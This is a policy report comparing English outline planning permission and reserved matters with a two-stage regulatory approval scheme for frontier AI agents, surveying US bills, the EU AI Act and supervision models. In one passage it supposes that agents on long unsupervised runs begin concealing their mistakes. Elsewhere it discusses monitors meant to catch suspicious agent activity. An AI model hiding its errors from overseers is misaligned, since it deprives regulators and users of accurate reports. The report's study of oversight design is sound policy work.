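# Outline permission and reserved matters in English planning law as a model for approving frontier AI deployments in stages

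## How outline permission works and what its AI counterpart would be

In English planning law, outline planning permission allows a council to approve a development in general terms, for example 300 homes and a school on a particular field, before anyone has designed the buildings. The developer later submits the details that the first approval left open, called "reserved matters", and can start building only once the council has approved them.

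A regulator could approve the most capable AI models in the same order, with a broad range of uses first and particular releases later. The rules would have to settle what the regulator checks at the first stage and what it can still refuse at the second. If the first approval already covers a dangerous use and the second deals only with details, that use may get through both stages. English councils have long experience of this problem with land, while legislators are still debating AI bills. No published work seems to compare the two, so the AI half of the comparison is an analogy drawn from planning law and writing about AI.

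To test the analogy, suppose a company asks a regulator to approve an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. The company will host the agent on its own servers. It wants approval for up to 1 million users, unsupervised runs of up to 8 hours, and three tools: web browsing, code execution and email. It has not yet decided who the first customers will be or exactly how it will monitor them. The regulator grants the approval, which this report calls the "example permission".

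### Planning permission

Anyone who wants to carry out "development" in England generally needs planning permission. Lord Justice Holgate set out in *Test Valley Borough Council v Chala Fiske* (2024) that the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 defines development as building, engineering, mining and other operations on land, and also any material change in the use of land or buildings. Someone who turns a warehouse into a nightclub may therefore need permission even if the outside stays the same.

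The decision belongs to the local planning authority, which is usually the district council. According to the government's guidance, *Making an application* (2014), anyone may apply to develop any plot of land, including somebody else's, as long as they notify the owner. Either elected councillors on a planning committee or the council's professional planning officers make the decision. Since November 2026, officers must decide every householder application and every minor one, up to nine homes or 1,000 square metres of commercial space. A larger scheme can go to the committee only if the committee's chair and the chief planning officer agree that it raises an issue of significance to the area. *Planning Decisions and Democratic Accountability* (2026), an article from London Forum, a network of the capital's civic societies, opposes the change and puts the officers' share of decisions in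 most London boroughs at about 95% even before it. The government's statutory guidance, *Planning Committees and the National Scheme of Delegation of Planning Functions*, traces the change to the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 and to regulations from 2026. An outline application for several hundred homes can still reach councillors, but no longer does so as a matter of course.

The decision-maker must consider the development plan, which contains the adopted planning policies for the area, and any other "material considerations". They must follow the plan unless material considerations indicate otherwise. At this stage the developer is not entitled to permission, and the authority can refuse it, grant it unconditionally, or grant it with conditions.

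A planning permission has an operative part, which describes the development that the authority allows, and conditions, which are binding limits or requirements attached to it. In the permission at issue in the Test Valley case, granted in 2017, the council allowed a solar farm on 72 hectares of Hampshire farmland. The operative part described a ground-mounted solar park with a substation, fencing, cameras and access tracks. Condition 2 required the developer to keep to the approved plans. Those plans did not show where the substation would stand, so condition 15 required the developer to obtain approval for its position, materials, lighting and access before starting work. The council could object to a badly placed substation at that stage, but it had already agreed that there would be one. It approved the details in June 2020.

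The Act lets authorities impose "such conditions as they think fit", but the courts require a condition to serve a planning purpose, to relate fairly and reasonably to the development, and not to be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it. In the example permission, the operative part would allow a hosted agent for stated uses, and a condition might require the company to keep logs of every unsupervised run. It matters whether a limit is in the operative part or in a condition, because a developer can later apply under section 73 of the Act for different conditions but not for a different operative part.

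### Outline permission and the five reserved matters

The solar farm had a full permission, which approves a detailed proposal. An outline permission approves much less detail. Section 92 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 defines it as a planning permission that reserves, for later approval, "matters not particularised in the application". That wording by itself would allow almost anything to wait. *The Town and Country Planning (Development Management Procedure) (England) Order 2015* supplies a closed list of five:

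- **Access:** how vehicles, cycles and pedestrians reach the site and move around it, and how those routes join the surrounding network.
- **Appearance:** whatever determines the visual impression of a building or place, including its architecture, materials, lighting and colour.
- **Landscaping:** the treatment of land other than buildings to improve or protect the amenities of the site and its area, for example with trees, fences, earthworks or gardens.
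- **Layout:** where buildings, routes and open spaces go and which way they face, in relation to each other and to their surroundings outside the development.
- **Scale:** the height, width and length of each building in relation to its surroundings.

A matter on this list is reserved only if the applicant leaves its details out of the outline application. A developer may reserve all five matters, or include details of access and layout and reserve the other three.

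An outline application needs less information than a full one, according to the RSPB, a bird conservation charity that publishes advice on planning applications. The charity lists large housing schemes as a common use, along with cases where the applicant plans to sell the site or is unsure of success. Planning Portal's *Outline planning consent*, a page on the website that handles planning applications, adds that applicants can find out early whether a scheme is viable. An AI company would probably also value an early answer, because it could learn whether a regulator will accept an email-sending agent at all before paying to build the monitoring, support and sales operation around one.

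The legal definition of reserved matters limits how much an AI regime could borrow directly, because the five matters mostly concern the form of a development. The list leaves out pollution, flood risk and the activities inside a building, so a council concerned about them must either address them when it decides the outline application or write a separate condition. An AI regulator would care most about hazards of that kind, so if it copied the idea of reserved matters, it would need its own list, with the company's precautions against misuse near the top.

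The 2015 Order also confines outline permission to "the erection of a building", so a developer who only wants to change the use of an existing building cannot use it to postpone the details. Giving a million people access to an agent looks more like a new use than a new building, since what matters is the activity and who takes part in it. The closest planning equivalent of many AI releases is therefore a type of development for which English law offers no outline stage. The comparison is still valid, but a regime for AI would have to extend the planning model beyond its current scope from the start.

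### The sequence and the time limits

For a large housing scheme the process usually runs as follows.

1. The developer applies for outline permission. The application states the proposed uses and how much development there will be for each, and leaves out details of the matters that the developer wants to reserve.
2. If the project requires an environmental impact assessment, the developer also submits an environmental statement, a report on the project's likely significant effects. The courts dealt with the obvious difficulty, that nobody has yet designed the project, in the Rochdale judgments.
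3. The authority grants or refuses outline permission. It has 8, 13 or 16 weeks, depending on the type of application, unless the applicant agrees to a longer period. An applicant who receives a refusal, unwelcome conditions or no answer can appeal to the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister.
4. The developer applies for approval of the reserved matters, either all together or one at a time.
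5. The authority approves or refuses the details. It may attach further conditions to an approval, provided that they stay within the subject of the reserved matters. The developer can appeal at this stage too.
6. The developer satisfies any condition that must be met before construction, such as a condition requiring an agreed plan to protect trees.
7. Work begins.

Section 92 puts two default time limits on this process. The developer must apply for approval of every reserved matter within three years of the outline permission, and must begin work within two years of the last approval. If the authority leaves these limits out of the permission, the Act treats them as included. The authority may choose longer or shorter periods and set separate deadlines for separate parts of a site, which helps with schemes built in phases over a decade or more.

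A permission can last longer than these limits seem to allow. If outline permission is granted on 1 March 2027, the developer has until the end of February 2030 to submit the last details. If the council takes six months to approve them, the developer can wait until about the start of September 2032 to begin, five and a half years after the original decision. The three-year limit applies only to the developer's application, so a slow council or a long appeal pushes the final date back further. Neither limit sets a deadline for finishing the work. A full permission in England is tighter because work must normally begin within three years of the grant.

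Developers have considerable freedom within the first three years. *Making an application* confirms that a developer who has approval for one set of details can apply again with alternatives for the same reserved matter. That freedom ends at the deadline. Estates Gazette, a property magazine, cites a 2002 case about the Coghurst Wood leisure park as a warning that approval of some reserved matters does not help an applicant who failed to apply for the others in time.

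Three years is a reasonable time to design a housing estate, but AI companies release new models every few months. Under the same default, a company could submit details in the third year for a model that did not exist when the regulator gave its first approval. A regime for AI would need much shorter periods, or would have to tie each first approval to a named model. Section 92 allows an authority to shorten the periods case by case, and that flexibility may be more useful to copy than the periods themselves.

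### What the second approval adds

Outline permission is itself a planning permission, and the approval of reserved matters only completes it. In *C G Fry & Son Limited v Secretary of State* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that the developer's right to build comes from the outline permission, subject to whatever conditions that permission contains. People new to the system often assume that the outline stage is provisional and the real permission comes later. Planning Portal encourages this mistake by telling applicants that they must submit reserved matters "to gain the right for development". That is a fair practical description, since nobody may start building without the second approval, but it misstates the legal source of the right.

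The authority's power therefore narrows after the first decision. At the second stage it can refuse only on grounds related to the matters it reserved, and it cannot go back on a principle it has already accepted. The court relied on a line of judgments that begins in 1967. A council that has given outline permission for 300 homes may reject a layout that puts 40 of them right against a railway line, and it may reject the next layout too if that one is also poor. But some version of the development has to be acceptable, and the council cannot refuse a layout because it no longer wants homes on the field. To stop the homes being built, it would have to revoke or modify the permission and pay compensation.

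Once a planning authority has granted outline permission, it can refuse only unacceptable details. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the risk lies in the details, which differs a great deal between a housing estate and an AI agent.

### The AI counterparts

A *frontier AI model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability. A *capability* is something that a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, whether or not its developer intended it. *Deployment* means making a model available for use, including to the staff of the company that built it. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the risk of a deployed model, such as checking who its users are, training it to refuse certain requests, or monitoring its activity. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with or without its safeguards.

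The example permission is a first-stage approval of a range of deployments. Suppose the company returns with a specific plan to serve 50,000 small businesses, limit the agent to email and web browsing, cap runs at 4 hours, and use an automatic monitor that halts suspicious activity. If the second stage follows planning law, the regulator can find that the monitor misses too much and refuse the plan until the company improves it. It cannot refuse on the ground that its staff now think no agent should send email unsupervised for hours at a time, because the first approval accepted that. Lawmakers could instead write a statute under which the first approval gives the company no rights, but the approval would then be much less useful to the company.

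The physical side of the comparison is weaker, because a model is software and is easier to copy and change than a building. A planning permission concerns a particular piece of land, and an officer who doubts whether a developer has followed the plans can go and look. While a company keeps a model on its own servers, a regulator can know where it is and require limits on its use. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), or a thief copies them, other people can run the model with no limit on users or hours. Updates also make oversight harder. A house stays much the same unless someone carries out further work, which may need its own permission, whereas a company can change a model overnight with no visible sign to its users. An evaluation from the month before may then no longer describe the model they are using.

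| Planning element | AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Local planning authority | AI regulator | Good |
| Operative part | Statement of the uses that the regulator allows | Good |
| Condition | Binding limit or duty, such as keeping logs | Good |
| Parameter, such as a maximum height | Maximum users, hours or tools | Fair |
| Outline permission | First-stage approval | Fair: outline permission covers buildings, and a deployment resembles a use |
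| Reserved matters | Details of one deployment, including its safeguards | Fair: the regulator needs a new list |
| Environmental statement | Evaluation results and a risk report | Fair: an update can make the results out of date |
| Site | The model and the servers that run it | **Poor:** a site is fixed, and people can copy software |
| Finished building | Deployed model | **Poor:** a building stays as built, and companies keep updating models |

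## Choosing between one approval and two stages

English planning law lets a developer with finished drawings apply for everything at once, while one with only a site and a rough idea can seek an approval that settles even less than outline permission does. Anyone designing a regime for frontier AI also has to decide early how many approvals to require, because that number determines how much the regulator knows when it first commits itself.

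### Four planning routes

| Route | What the applicant must settle first | What the first decision gives | What the council decides later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full permission | The whole scheme, including its design | The right to build, subject to conditions | Only details that a condition holds back |
| Outline permission | The uses, the amount of development and any details not reserved | A planning permission, though work must wait | The reserved matters |
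| Hybrid application | Every detail for one part of the site, an outline for the rest | Full permission for the first part, outline permission for the rest | The reserved matters for the rest |
| Permission in principle | Location, land use and amount of development | Acceptance of the principle, but no planning permission | Everything else |

A full application requires the most work before the first decision. The company in the example permission would have to choose its first customers and finish its monitor before applying. The regulator could then judge the agent and its safeguards together, which is an advantage for safety, but the company would lose the early answer that an outline application offers.

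Developers of large sites often make hybrid applications, for instance with full details of the main road and the first hundred homes and an outline of the later phases. The AI company could likewise seek full approval to serve its 50,000 small businesses and outline approval for the rest of the million users. A council that grants a hybrid application approves both parts on the same day, so it accepts the principle of the later phases before it can learn anything from the first. The AI company's first customers would still expose problems before most of the others arrived, but a regulator that wants to learn from them before accepting the rest in principle has to postpone the whole decision on the rest.

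Permission in principle separates the two decisions more sharply than outline permission does. Parliament created it in the Housing and Planning Act 2016. A council can grant it by listing a site in one part of its register of brownfield (previously developed) land, and since June 2018 developers have been able to apply for it themselves for schemes of fewer than ten homes. The council has five weeks to decide an application. It considers only the location, the land use and the amount of development, and it cannot attach conditions. The developer then applies for "technical details consent", which covers everything else, including issues outside the five reserved matters, such as drainage and contaminated soil.

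Under the permission in principle route, only the second decision, on technical details, grants planning permission, whereas under the outline route the first decision does. Section 70 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 still requires the council to decide the technical details in accordance with the permission in principle, unless that permission has been in force for longer than a period set by ministers and circumstances have changed materially. The council can then reconsider the principle. Outline permission has no such exception. The exception would be more useful to an AI regulator than to most councils, because the regulator may learn a lot about a model within months of approving it.

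Parliament opened the application route for permission in principle to small schemes only, and a project that needs an environmental impact assessment cannot use permission in principle at all. Where a development may seriously harm the environment, English law requires the evidence before anyone accepts the principle of development. A regulator that gave frontier models a quick first approval on three facts would be applying the lightest planning procedure to the kind of case that English law excludes from it.

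### Five regimes for frontier AI

Some AI regimes have a *gate*, which a company may not pass until someone approves. Others have a *power to block*, under which the company may go ahead unless someone steps in. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or unsure, because the company must then wait under a gate but can release the model under a power to block.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three American bills. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Two other regimes already operate, one in the United States and one in the European Union.

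| Regime | Gates before release | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | One | Independent verification organisations | The new Commerce regulator | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | None, but the model must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | None | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department | Revision of a bill that is in a House committee |
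| US administration's practice | One in effect | Federal agencies | The administration | Operating under unpublished rules |
| EU AI Act | None | The company, and the Commission if it chooses | The European Commission | In force |

None of the three bills is law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

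Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Of the bills, it is the closest to full planning permission, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check a developer's safety work, would do the testing. A single approval protects the public only to the extent that the application describes what will happen after release. If a company applies for approval of "the model" without specifying its tools, users and running times, and the regulator agrees, the regulator has in effect granted outline permission with no reserved matters.

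The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test each model before deployment, including, as Hashim and colleagues note, deployment to the company's own staff. The company would have to meet standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require companies to keep the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development within bounds, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. These bounds resemble planning parameters such as height limits, except that they apply to the process of building models rather than to the finished product.

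The sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules. Beyer said the three were still asking experts for comments on the text, so the details may change. The emergency power would start almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. They regard this delay as the draft's biggest problem.

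The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other sponsors. BillTrack50, a service that follows legislation, lists its last action as referral to committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. One change is that the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least of the three bills and contains no binding federal safety standards.

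In the July version, a company informs the government and the public but does not ask permission. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks before or when deploying it. Companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

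That power has tight limits. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could go to court. The burden of proof therefore falls on the government, whereas the MONITOR Act makes the company wait. Who bears that burden may decide the outcome when nobody understands the risk yet, because the government would struggle to show that the danger is imminent and the company would find it just as hard to show that there is none.

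Other proposals would put stronger or weaker controls on release. A Senate draft from September would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, created a power to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published in June, would require an evaluation that cannot prevent a release. If the evaluator runs late, the developer may release the model anyway, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Such an evaluation would inform the public and later enforcement, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

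The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval before a general-purpose model is released either. Companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers after a model has reached the market, so millions of people may already be using the first model it refuses.

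### Approval without a statute

The US administration's practice developed in a few months. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. Axios reported in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that the order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access up to 30 days before public release. The order also stated that it authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

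Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. On 26 June OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. On 8 July the administration cleared a general release. These events are described in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank. The centre is a fierce critic of the president, so its warnings about political abuse need some caution. But its account of GPT-5.6 rests on OpenAI's own announcement, and Hashim and colleagues also describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the administration already does.

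In planning terms, this is a single approval with no published policy behind it. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but has not released it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). A company cannot tell in advance which results would lead to a refusal and has no equivalent of a planning appeal. The regulator's independence is also in doubt. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026). The administration keeps adding requirements, most recently a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

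The episode shows that a government can hold back a frontier model and then clear it quickly, in this case within 12 days. It also shows the drawback of acting without a statute. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to make that power subject to disclosure and court review. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would partly meet that aim by making the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

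### A gate for training and a gate for deployment

None of these regimes approves a broad range of uses first and particular deployments later. An earlier proposal, Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), would instead require the largest AI projects to get one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. Salvador based this on how American regulators approve medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety by experiment before selling them.

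At the training gate, the model does not exist yet, so no one can test it. The regulator can review the company's security, its evaluation plans and the size of the project. When the company returns with a trained model, the regulator can examine its capabilities and still refuse deployment. Salvador's design therefore does not commit the regulator in advance, as outline permission does, but it gives the company much less certainty. A company might spend a billion dollars on an approved training run and then be unable to sell the resulting model.

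Salvador acknowledged several difficulties, including how to specify what a model must achieve before deployment and how to make experiments on models reliable. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell went further, arguing that approval regulation, applied simply, would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and a trial can measure whether patients recover. But a model changes with fine-tuning and gains abilities from the software around it, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved. Nor can anyone list the possible harmful outcomes and assign each a probability. Carpenter and Ezell added that risks can spread from one system or actor to another, and that several companies may share the work of building and deploying one product.

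Legislators have since partly answered the first objection in the July FRONTIER Act, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later substantial modification. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A court could use these definitions to decide whether the law covers a model, but they do not help anyone estimate how likely the harm is, so the second objection stands. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology found that the severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint depended on methods that do not yet exist.

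Whether deep uncertainty favours two stages depends on what the regulator may do with what it learns between them. Suppose that six months after granting the example permission, researchers discover that agents running for more than five hours often begin to conceal their mistakes. Under Salvador's scheme, or under a law with the exception that applies to permission in principle, the regulator could refuse long runs because of this discovery. Under an outline permission that had accepted 8-hour runs, it could insist on better monitoring, but if no monitor worked well enough, it would find it hard to refuse the runs it had already accepted. Because an outline permission commits the regulator when it knows least, two stages of this kind can be worse than a single late approval when the evidence is improving quickly.

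Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the problems with approval regulation, so they did not reject it for good. That leaves open what a government should do in the meantime.

### Supervising the company instead

One option is to regulate the developer continuously instead of requiring approval at set stages. Bank supervisors read a bank's records, question its staff and order changes when its controls look weak, but they do not approve each loan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a similar focus on the company, with rules triggered by features of the developer, such as its research spending, rather than by the computing power used to train a model. The tiers in the July FRONTIER Act follow much the same logic.

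Supervision has advantages over a gate. Carpenter and Ezell's problem of defining the product mostly disappears, because the supervisor looks at whatever the company is doing. Supervisors can also see a model while only the company's staff are using it, before a gate at public release would apply, and they can see what happens between releases. If the agent in the example permission started sending emails that nobody had asked for in its third week, a supervisor with access to the logs could find out that week, without waiting for the company's next application.

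Supervision also has practical weaknesses. Supervisors must understand frontier models well enough to challenge the people who build them, and the companies compete to hire the same experts. Supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to share the views of its staff. The July FRONTIER Act requires annual reports to Congress on whether verification organisations remain independent of the industry, which addresses a version of this problem. Above all, a supervisor with doubts but no proof may let a release go ahead, because the company is free to proceed until someone orders it to stop.

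Banking is also a poor argument for abolishing approval decisions, because a bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, and its supervision is backed by the power to withdraw that licence. The SAFE AI Act would combine approval and supervision differently, with evaluators inside the company and a Secretary who can block a release. English planning offers little guidance on this kind of supervision. A council can inspect a building site, but it does not place officers in the developer's design studio, and it loses most of its interest in a scheme once people have moved in. For AI, the months after release may be the most informative, so a regime that copied planning's two decisions would still need supervision between and after them.

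### Planning years and release weeks

The obvious objection to any approval requirement is that it would take too long. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one every 12 days. A council normally has 13 weeks to decide a major planning application. If a regulator took that long to review a Google model, and Google kept up its pace, about seven more would be ready before the review ended. Even with the 30 days in the US voluntary scheme, the government would be reviewing two or three models from Google alone at any time.

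Planning is slower than AI development partly for reasons that have little to do with approvals. An outline permission can last five years or more, but most of that time is for the developer to design the scheme, find money and sell plots. For AI, the important factors are how long each decision takes and how many releases one first approval can cover.

Two stages can save work if releases have a lot in common. Suppose that a full review and a first-stage approval each take 13 weeks of a regulator's work, and a second-stage check takes two. Under a single-stage regime, four models need four full reviews, or 52 weeks. If one first-stage approval covers all four, the total is 21 weeks: 13 for the approval and eight for the four checks. If the four models need three first-stage approvals between them, the total is 47 weeks and the saving is small. If each model needs its own, the total rises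 to 60 weeks and the second stage has only added work. With these figures, staging saves work for *n* releases and *k* first-stage approvals when 13*k* + 2*n* is less than 13*n*.

These durations are invented, but the relationship holds whenever the second check is much shorter than the first. The company benefits too, because its fourth model waits two weeks instead of 13. This is risky because the saving comes entirely from what the second check leaves out. If the fourth model can do something that the first could not, a two-week look at its safeguards may miss the change, and the regulator will have saved time by relying on old evidence. Companies would also have an incentive to describe a new model as a variant of an approved one.

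### When two stages beat one

Staging is worthwhile only if the company needs an answer before it can supply the details. A housebuilder that wants to raise money or sell the land often does. An AI company that has already trained its model, built the safeguards and signed its customers gains little from a separate first approval, so the regulator might as well review everything at once. Staging makes more sense when a company is deciding whether to build a monitoring system for a million users, or expects to serve several groups of customers with different safeguards.

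The first approval must also settle a question whose answer will last. It could settle whether the model will remain on the company's own servers, since later updates need not change that, but it is poorly suited to settling whether the model can help with a cyberattack, since the next update might change the answer. The more a first approval rests on test results that will soon be out of date, the less useful it is. If almost every release needs a new first approval, a single review takes less work.

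Two stages are safer than one early approval if most of the danger lies in matters that the regulator can still refuse at the second stage, such as weak identity checks or a monitor that misses too much. If the danger lies in the model itself, the regulator needs either to test the finished model before approving its deployment in principle or to keep the power to reconsider that approval. Drafters could start from the wording of the exception for permission in principle, which depends on the passage of time and a material change in circumstances, though an AI law would probably need a waiting period of weeks or none at all.

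Finally, the regulator must be able to keep up with new releases. At Google's autumn pace, a two-week check would still be running when the next model arrived, so the regulator would need enough staff to examine two models at once for each company. Without them, it would face pressure to approve details without checking them properly, leaving the first approval as the only meaningful one. The example permission meets some of these conditions. The company does not yet know who its customers will be or how it will monitor the agent, and it will keep the agent on its own servers. But the regulator would also have to accept 8-hour unsupervised runs on today's evidence. If it cannot reconsider them later, it would do better to leave them out of the first approval.

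## What the first application must fix and what it may leave open

Outline permission gives a developer lasting rights based on an incomplete application, so English law sets a minimum that the applicant must settle at the start. A regulator that used this model for AI would also need to set a minimum, along with limits that remain meaningful after the technology changes.

### The minimum contents

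The application needs to state the uses and the amount of each, such as 300 homes and a school of up to 2,500 square metres, and include a location plan. According to *Making an application*, a red line on the plan should enclose all the land the scheme needs, including parking, landscaping and the land for a junction with the public road. A blue line goes around any other nearby land the applicant owns. The council should make sure the applicant's description of the development is accurate before it consults the public.

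Article 5(3) of *The Town and Country Planning (Development Management Procedure) (England) Order 2015* requires a developer who reserves access to indicate the area where each access point will be. The developer can settle the exact width of a junction later, but the council needs to know its general position before deciding whether to approve the homes in principle. It may not want 300 homes there at all if their traffic would come out onto a village lane instead of the main road.

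The applicant chooses which matters to reserve, but if the council thinks the application ought to include details of one of them, it can ask for those details within a month of receiving the application. Welwyn Hatfield Council's *Validation Checklist* says the council may request indicative drawings if it cannot decide without them. Councils can also publish a list of other documents they expect, but each request must be reasonable for the scale of the scheme and concern something likely to matter to the decision. An AI regulator could publish a similar list of evaluations, so that companies knew before applying what evidence they needed.

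### Binding and illustrative drawings

Most developers of large sites submit more than the minimum, because councillors want to see what 300 homes on a field would look like. If the applicant marks a layout "for illustrative purposes only", or makes clear in some other way that it is not formally part of the application, the layout stays open. Otherwise, the council must treat it as part of the proposal and cannot reserve layout for later, even if the applicant meant it only as a sketch.

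Illustrative drawings still count as evidence. Bradford Council's *National Requirements* says the council will disregard details of matters that are not for consideration, except where they help to show whether an acceptable scheme is possible. This exception matters because once the council has approved 300 homes, it has to accept some layout for them, so it should first see at least one that works. If the developer's own architect cannot fit 300 homes on the site without flooding the gardens, the council should approve fewer.

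The developer does not have to build the version in the picture, so residents who support a scheme because of an attractive illustration may get something much plainer within the binding limits.

### Parameter plans, specifications and design codes

For a large outline scheme, those limits usually come in a set of documents. *Parameter plans* are drawings that each fix one kind of limit across the site, such as land uses, main routes, open space or maximum building heights. A *development specification* states the quantities, often in a table of maximum floorspace for each use. A *design code* sets rules for the later design work, such as requiring front doors to face the street or buildings on a certain road to stand 3 metres back from the pavement. A condition requires every reserved-matters application to comply with these documents. Developers also prepare them because the Rochdale judgments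 require an outline scheme to have limits that an environmental assessment can test.

Suppose the parameter plan for the field of 300 homes allows buildings up to 12 metres high in the centre and up to 8 metres along the southern edge, beside existing cottages. The specification divides the housing into three plots, with maximums of 120, 110 and 100 homes. These add up to 330, but the specification caps the whole site at 300. The developer can move homes between plots as the market changes, and can fill any two plots completely, but not all three.

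The *envelope* of the permission is everything that fits within these figures. To see what the council has agreed to, an officer should look at its limits, where every building is as tall as the plan allows and the developer has put as many homes as possible next to the cottages. The overall cap matters because separate maximums don't limit the combined effect of reaching several at once.

### Operative part or condition

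Whoever drafts the permission must also decide where to put each limit. Under the Finney judgment, section 73 cannot be used to change the operative part of a permission. If the limit "up to 300 homes" is in the operative part, a developer who wants 350 must make a new application, and the council can reconsider the whole scheme.

A developer can use section 73 to ask for a looser condition, but the council cannot use it to impose a tighter one. Conditions therefore suit limits that may turn out to be too strict, not ones that may turn out to be too generous. If the right figure is uncertain, the cautious course is to put a low number in a condition and let the developer come back with evidence for a higher one.

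The operative part of a permission, which describes what the owner may do, is a weak way to limit the use of land. In *I'm Your Man*, a High Court case from the late 1990s, a permission described the use of a building as temporary, for seven years, but no condition required the use to stop. The court held that the use could continue indefinitely. To forbid the owner from doing more than the permission describes, the council generally needs a condition. Construction is different, since someone who builds a 301st house under a permission for 300 has built that house without permission.

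AI deployment resembles a use of land, so if a regime borrowed English law unchanged, it could approve an agent "for up to 1 million users" and the company could still serve 3 million. A careful planning lawyer would put the number in a condition, to make it enforceable, and also in the operative part, so that a later application could not remove it. An AI statute could solve the problem more simply by making every limit in an approval binding, wherever it appears, and requiring the regulator to say which limits the company may apply to change.

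### The example permission as a schedule

With those choices made, the example permission might look like this.

| Subject | Position | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Operative part and condition 1 | The company runs the agent only on its own servers and does not release the weights |
| Tools | Operative part and condition 2 | Web browsing, code execution and email |
| Users | Condition 3 | No more than 1 million |
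| Unsupervised runs | Condition 4 | No more than 8 hours each |
| Reserved matters | Condition 5 | Monitoring plan, user verification, tool permissions by sector, order of release |

The company can apply later for more users or longer runs. But it needs a new first-stage approval to release the weights or add a fourth tool, such as one that makes payments.

The monitoring plan will describe how the company watches the runs and what would make it stop one. User verification covers how the company checks who its customers are. Tool permissions by sector allow the regulator to treat a law firm differently from a debt collector. The order of release determines which customers come first and how long the company waits before adding more.

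Under planning rules, the regulator could refuse debt collectors the email tool if the company's precautions for them were poor, but it could not refuse the tool to every sector in turn.

A rule like the one on access points would make these reserved matters safer. The company can leave the details of its monitor until later, but it should state in the first application what the monitor will be able to read. The regulator may be willing to accept 8-hour runs with a monitor that reads every command the agent runs, but not with one that reads only the agent's emails. The company should also submit an illustrative monitor, with test results, to show that at least one acceptable version exists.

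AI companies have started to publish figures that could help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on the company's systems. A regulator could ask for the equivalent figure for customers' agents and require a minimum score in the first approval, while leaving the monitor's design open.

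### Testing the four limits

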